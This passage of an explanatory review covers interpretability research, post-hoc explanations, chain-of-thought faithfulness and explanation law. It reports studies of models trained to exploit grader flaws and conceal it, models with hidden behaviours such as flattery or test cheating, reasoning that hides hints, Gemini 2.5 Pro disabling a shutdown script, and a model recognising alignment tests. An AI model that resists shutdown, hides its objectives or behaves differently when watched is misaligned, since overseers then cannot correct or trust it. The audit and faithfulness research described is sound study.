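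Newer evidence also suggests that the benefits to ordinary users are small. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and showed about half of them the curves of an additive model. Among the 180 who had to decide whether to rely on the model, 64 percent of those who saw the curves relied on it, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share from 51 to 74 percent. The average error was 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without, a difference that could easily be chance. A modest benefit is still possible, because participants saw the curves only once, before they started, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to reliably detect an effect this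 small.

People can also mistake a large amount of information for transparency. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass. The 83 participants never saw the rule, and none of them worked it out. Those who got the most additional detail, all of it accurate, agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others. The experiment shows that a bank could publish a great deal about a simple model and still leave out the rule it uses. It doesn't count against readable models, since stating the rule in one sentence would have exposed the discrimination.

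### When a simple kind of model is hard to follow

In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. The weight on the total number of rooms was negative, to compensate for the overlap with bedrooms. Someone could easily take this to mean that an extra room makes an apartment cheaper.

Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable. If transparency means a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of features is not transparent, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. A person could read any one of the 7,705 weights in the regression behind Goel and colleagues' police scoring system, but couldn't keep track of how they combine.

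Trees complicate this, because one case uses only a small part of the model. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints, but Dana would need to answer only ten questions to check her own refusal. The regulator who wants to understand the whole lending policy would have to read the entire tree.

Lipton also considers a weaker standard, under which each part of the model must make sense by itself. This standard rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. If a bank's formula includes "the logarithm of debt divided by account age, minus the regional average", Dana learns very little from the weight on that feature, even if the formula has only three terms. Analysts often build such features to make a simple model as accurate as a complex one, which moves some of the complexity from the model into its inputs.

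### Labels that hide something else

Concept bottlenecks replace obscure features with familiar concepts, but the number a model assigns to a concept may carry other information. Suppose a model has to tell apart two species of bird using only the concept "yellow wing", and both species have yellow wings. The correct value is 1 for both, but the model can output any number between 0 and 1. If its designers train the part that predicts the concept together with the part that predicts the species, the first part can learn to output 0.85 for one species and 0.95 for the other, and the second can separate them with a cut-off at 0.9.

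This is called concept leakage. A user who sees a high value for "yellow wing" in both cases will misunderstand how the model told the birds apart. If she raises the first bird's value from 0.85 to 1 to confirm that its wing is yellow, the model wrongly changes its answer to the other species. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept models encode extra information this way and that the natural remedies don't fully prevent it.

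Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would fix this problem, but the model could then no longer distinguish the two species. Another option is to give the extra information its own unlabelled path, as some language models do. Mahinpei and colleagues proposed this, according to Gao, Meng and colleagues. It is more transparent, but users then need to know how much of the decision depends on the unlabelled part.

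*findr* (2026) studies credit models that add a neural network's output to a set of readable weights. On one lender's data, the weights alone usually gave the same decision as the full model. On credit data from Taiwan, the weights were still informative, but a reader also had to examine the neural network to understand the model. A bank that published only the weights would therefore explain the first model almost completely but the second only partly.

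Prototype networks have a similar weakness, because their explanations present pairs of image patches as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, tested ProtoPNet, which classifies birds by comparing image patches with stored examples. They found that specially crafted changes to an image could make the network match patches that look nothing alike to a person. Even ordinary JPEG compression artifacts could mislead it. The network still calculated its score correctly from the similarities, but "similar" no longer meant what a viewer would assume.

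Researchers have tried to fix this in two ways. In 2021, Nauta and colleagues proposed altering an image's colour, texture, shape, contrast and saturation to find which of these a prototype responds to. This is useful, but it amounts to a post-hoc explanation of a model that was supposed not to need one. Their later design, PIP-Net, instead trains the network to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of one patch. That should bring the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's for the kinds of alteration used in training, but not necessarily for others.

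## When is explaining a model after the fact good enough?

Nobody has built a readable model that can answer an arbitrary letter or write software. Even Steerling, the language model built around named concepts, does most of its computation in a network people can't read. Anyone who rejects post-hoc explanation for such tasks has to give up the models or use them without explanation.

### The case for explaining black boxes

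Post-hoc explanations can be useful even if they are often wrong, as long as someone tests each one before relying on it. For example, if SHAP points to the age of Dana's accounts, the bank can rerun the forest with older accounts before telling her anything, and ruling out a wrong explanation takes only a few seconds.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure for language models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds "min" to a random whole number below "max", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. A second model, acting as investigator, hypothesized that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1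 of 30 answers. This explanation leaves out Gemma's internal computation, but a programmer could act on it. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit. They don't treat the investigator's written explanations as correct, because many probably miss part of the cause.

Scientists can use explanations as leads too, though testing them takes more work. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest how something in the world *might* work. They argue that the suggestion needs support from outside the model, such as established theory or an experiment, even to count as a serious candidate. For some scientific work, a black box can be enough. Gambhir and colleagues say that physicists who want a fast substitute for a slow simulation can use one if its predictions match the simulation's and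 they know where it fails.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on trials that show whether a treatment helps. London concludes that regulators should care more about whether a model is accurate and reliable for a specific use than about whether anyone can explain it.

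This is a good argument when someone has tested what happens when people use the model. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Only a trial in which doctors acted on its advice would have measured the harm of sending asthma patients home. The argument is also weaker in Dana's case, because a patient mainly wants the drug to work, but a refused applicant may want to correct an error or contest the decision, and the model's good average record doesn't help her do either.

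### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's behaviour, so they can't check whether an explanation is right. They can get around this by planting a cause themselves and asking others to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue high scores from the automated grader used in its training, including by exploiting the grader's flaws, and not to admit this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

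The result shows that people can uncover a planted objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much each tool helped. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the tools separately. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

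| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's own predictions of what a user would write, from varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Replies with the opening words already fixed, from varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Replies after pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

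The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They also depend heavily on the helper model that writes the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use the model's internals gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models to investigate, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by almost four points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they sometimes helped a lot. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about programming competitions, but the investigator still failed to guess the cheating.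 A more capable investigator might make better use of such clues.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation-reading tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But the output of one tool, which describes activations in words, included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed it.

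One suggested reason for the contrast with planted objectives is that narrow training often leaves traces of a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for something out of place. When ordinary behaviour has a cause in the prompt, as with "max" and "min", nothing looks out of place.

Their experiment excluded tools that change activations, since using them would come close to running the test itself, so the results don't count against those tools. But the results weaken the claim that reading activations is a good way to get hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which one of the tools had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and found Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

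### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

In the 2022 experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, explanations made the fraud analysts slower, as well as more confident, than the model's risk score alone did. The analysts' average review time was 79 seconds without the score and 51 seconds with it. Adding an explanation raised the average to between 58 and 67 seconds, depending on the method.

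An earlier study with the same analysts concluded that explanations improved their accuracy. Half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, compared with about 15 percent of purchases sent for review in practice. The study also counted every mistake equally, regardless of the purchase's value. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed both, and the benefit disappeared. Their study had only three analysts, who all saw the explanations last, so practice may have affected the results.

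A larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and compared reviews made with each of eight versions of SHAP's scores to reviews made with no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest benefit. Three versions substantially raised reviewers' confidence, and the conditional version made the odds of reporting greater confidence about 1.6 times as high. Explanations that scored better on standard measures of faithfulness weren't clearer to the people who used them.

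Explanations help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive writing, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. Whether explanations help may depend on what people already know. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model had learned the same signs of fraud that the analysts already looked for, in which case an explanation had little to add. Few people have comparable practice at spotting deceptive writing.

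### Asking the model for its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in words. If a user asks for reasons after the answer, the reply is a post-hoc explanation. Reasoning models also write out steps before answering. These steps can influence the answer because they become part of the model's input, but they may still leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers test for omissions in a model's stated reasoning by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

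Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with no strong relationship to model size. It also varied by hint, from 79 percent for a supposedly stolen answer key to only 36 percent for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's version, almost double the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The judge matters too. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged its reasoning, and 99 percent with a method that searched for keywords before using other judges. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning never states that the model relied on the professor's opinion.

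Someone who sees only the final answer learns less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55 percent of the responses that a hint had influenced mentioned it in the reasoning but not in the answer. Another 12 percent mentioned it in neither place. Young also cites a more worrying finding by Chen, Benton and colleagues that a model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Its reasoning therefore rarely revealed the behaviour that a supervisor would most want to catch.

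Hints are an artificial test, and stated reasons do better on a more ordinary one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, together with an explanation. Other models then predicted the decision for a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

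gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 75 to 80 percent, it removes 5 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 20 percent. The 18 models achieved gains of 11 to 37 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

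A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this in a different test. They trained two small models on the same data to predict how edits would change behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The tests are too different for either result to settle the question.

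Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also that models often keep writing reasoning after they have reached an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to test whether they affect what follows, and reports that the reasoning's influence depends on the task's difficulty. So a long calculation is better evidence of how a model got its answer than a paragraph about why it rejected Dana, which it could have written even if those reasons played no part in the decision.

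Anyone who tests a model's stated reasons has to repeat the test, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The paper also points out that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and the team recommend starting with a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal, and trying the simplest method first.

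They draw this lesson partly from their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a network's activity, without knowing how useful an improvement was. They learned more by testing the practical prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data. That prediction was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

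In one example, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

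The reasoning was only needed as a source of guesses here, so it didn't matter much whether it was faithful. The test is good evidence that clearer instructions fix the problem. It is weaker evidence that the model was confused, since a model that resisted shutdown whenever its instructions were ambiguous would have behaved the same way.

The team's other main example did use the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it was good at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Nanda (2025) stresses in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

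In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, replied that people who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Complete understanding would matter most when researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour which hypothesis is right, for example whether it is behaving well only to avoid detection. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests of understanding, but sees passing them as a target for researchers.

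One commenter on Gao's essay replied that no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that even approximate arguments are difficult because networks compensate when researchers disable a part. Another worried that using an interpretability tool to correct a model rewards the model for evading the tool. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging research by whether a chosen measure improves. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps miss something, but agrees with the pragmatists that research has to be tied to actual behaviour.

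The experiments with planted and natural behaviour support the pragmatists in one respect, because without a measurable task researchers would not have known that some tools that sound informative don't help. But tools that helped find planted behaviour did not help with natural behaviour, which shows the danger of the pragmatic approach.

### What the law requires

European and American rules on explaining decisions mostly demand an accurate account, and leave the choice of model to the company.

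In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that she must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. This requires a faithful explanation but not a readable model. The court said that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A counterfactual could therefore satisfy the ruling if it has been tested, but an explanation that is merely plausible could not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then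 weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision significantly affects someone. It doesn't require a readable model or explicitly require a faithful explanation, though a false one would hardly be meaningful. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. If this happens, applicants could make little use of Article 86 until those rules apply.

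The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. "Your score was too low" isn't specific enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, so faithfulness is again required. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

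The commentary also lets lenders choose the baseline. A lender may look for the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose a scoring system gives Dana these points:

| | Dana | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Account age | 15 | 27 | 26 |

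Compared with all applicants, she lost 15 points on debt and 12 on account age, so debt comes first. Compared with those who just passed, she lost 8 points on debt and 11 on account age, so account age comes first. Both orders are lawful and describe the model correctly.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, warned lenders that they must be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, and that this may be impossible for some opaque models. The duty to give accurate reasons would remain even if the bureau withdrew this guidance. A lender that can't verify its explanations therefore has a legal reason to prefer a readable model, even though no rule requires one. Rudin's proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes would go further than any of these laws.

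### Choosing an approach

The table applies the evidence to common situations. An explanation counts as testable if someone can run an experiment that could show it to be wrong. "Readable alternative" means an interpretable model that makes about as few mistakes on the organisation's own data as the model being explained.

| Stakes | Readable alternative? | Question | Testable? | Reasonable choice |
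|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Why did the model refuse this person? | Yes, by hand | Use the readable model |
| High | No | What change would have altered this decision? | Yes, by rerunning the model | Keep the black box and report only changes that someone has tested |
| High | No | Which factor counted most? | Partly, because the answer depends on the baseline | State the baseline and report the range of answers |
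| High | No | Does using the model do more good than harm? | Yes, in a trial of its use | Run the trial, and don't offer an explanation as a substitute |
| High | No | Is the model free of hidden objectives? | Not with current tools | Treat a clean result as weak evidence and limit what the model can do |
| Low | Either | What is causing this error? | Yes, by editing the input | Take guesses from any source, including the model's own reasons, and test them |
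| Low | No | Why did the model write this sentence? | Often not | Treat the explanation as a guess |
| Any | Either | How does the world work? | Only by studying the world | Use the explanation to choose the next experiment |
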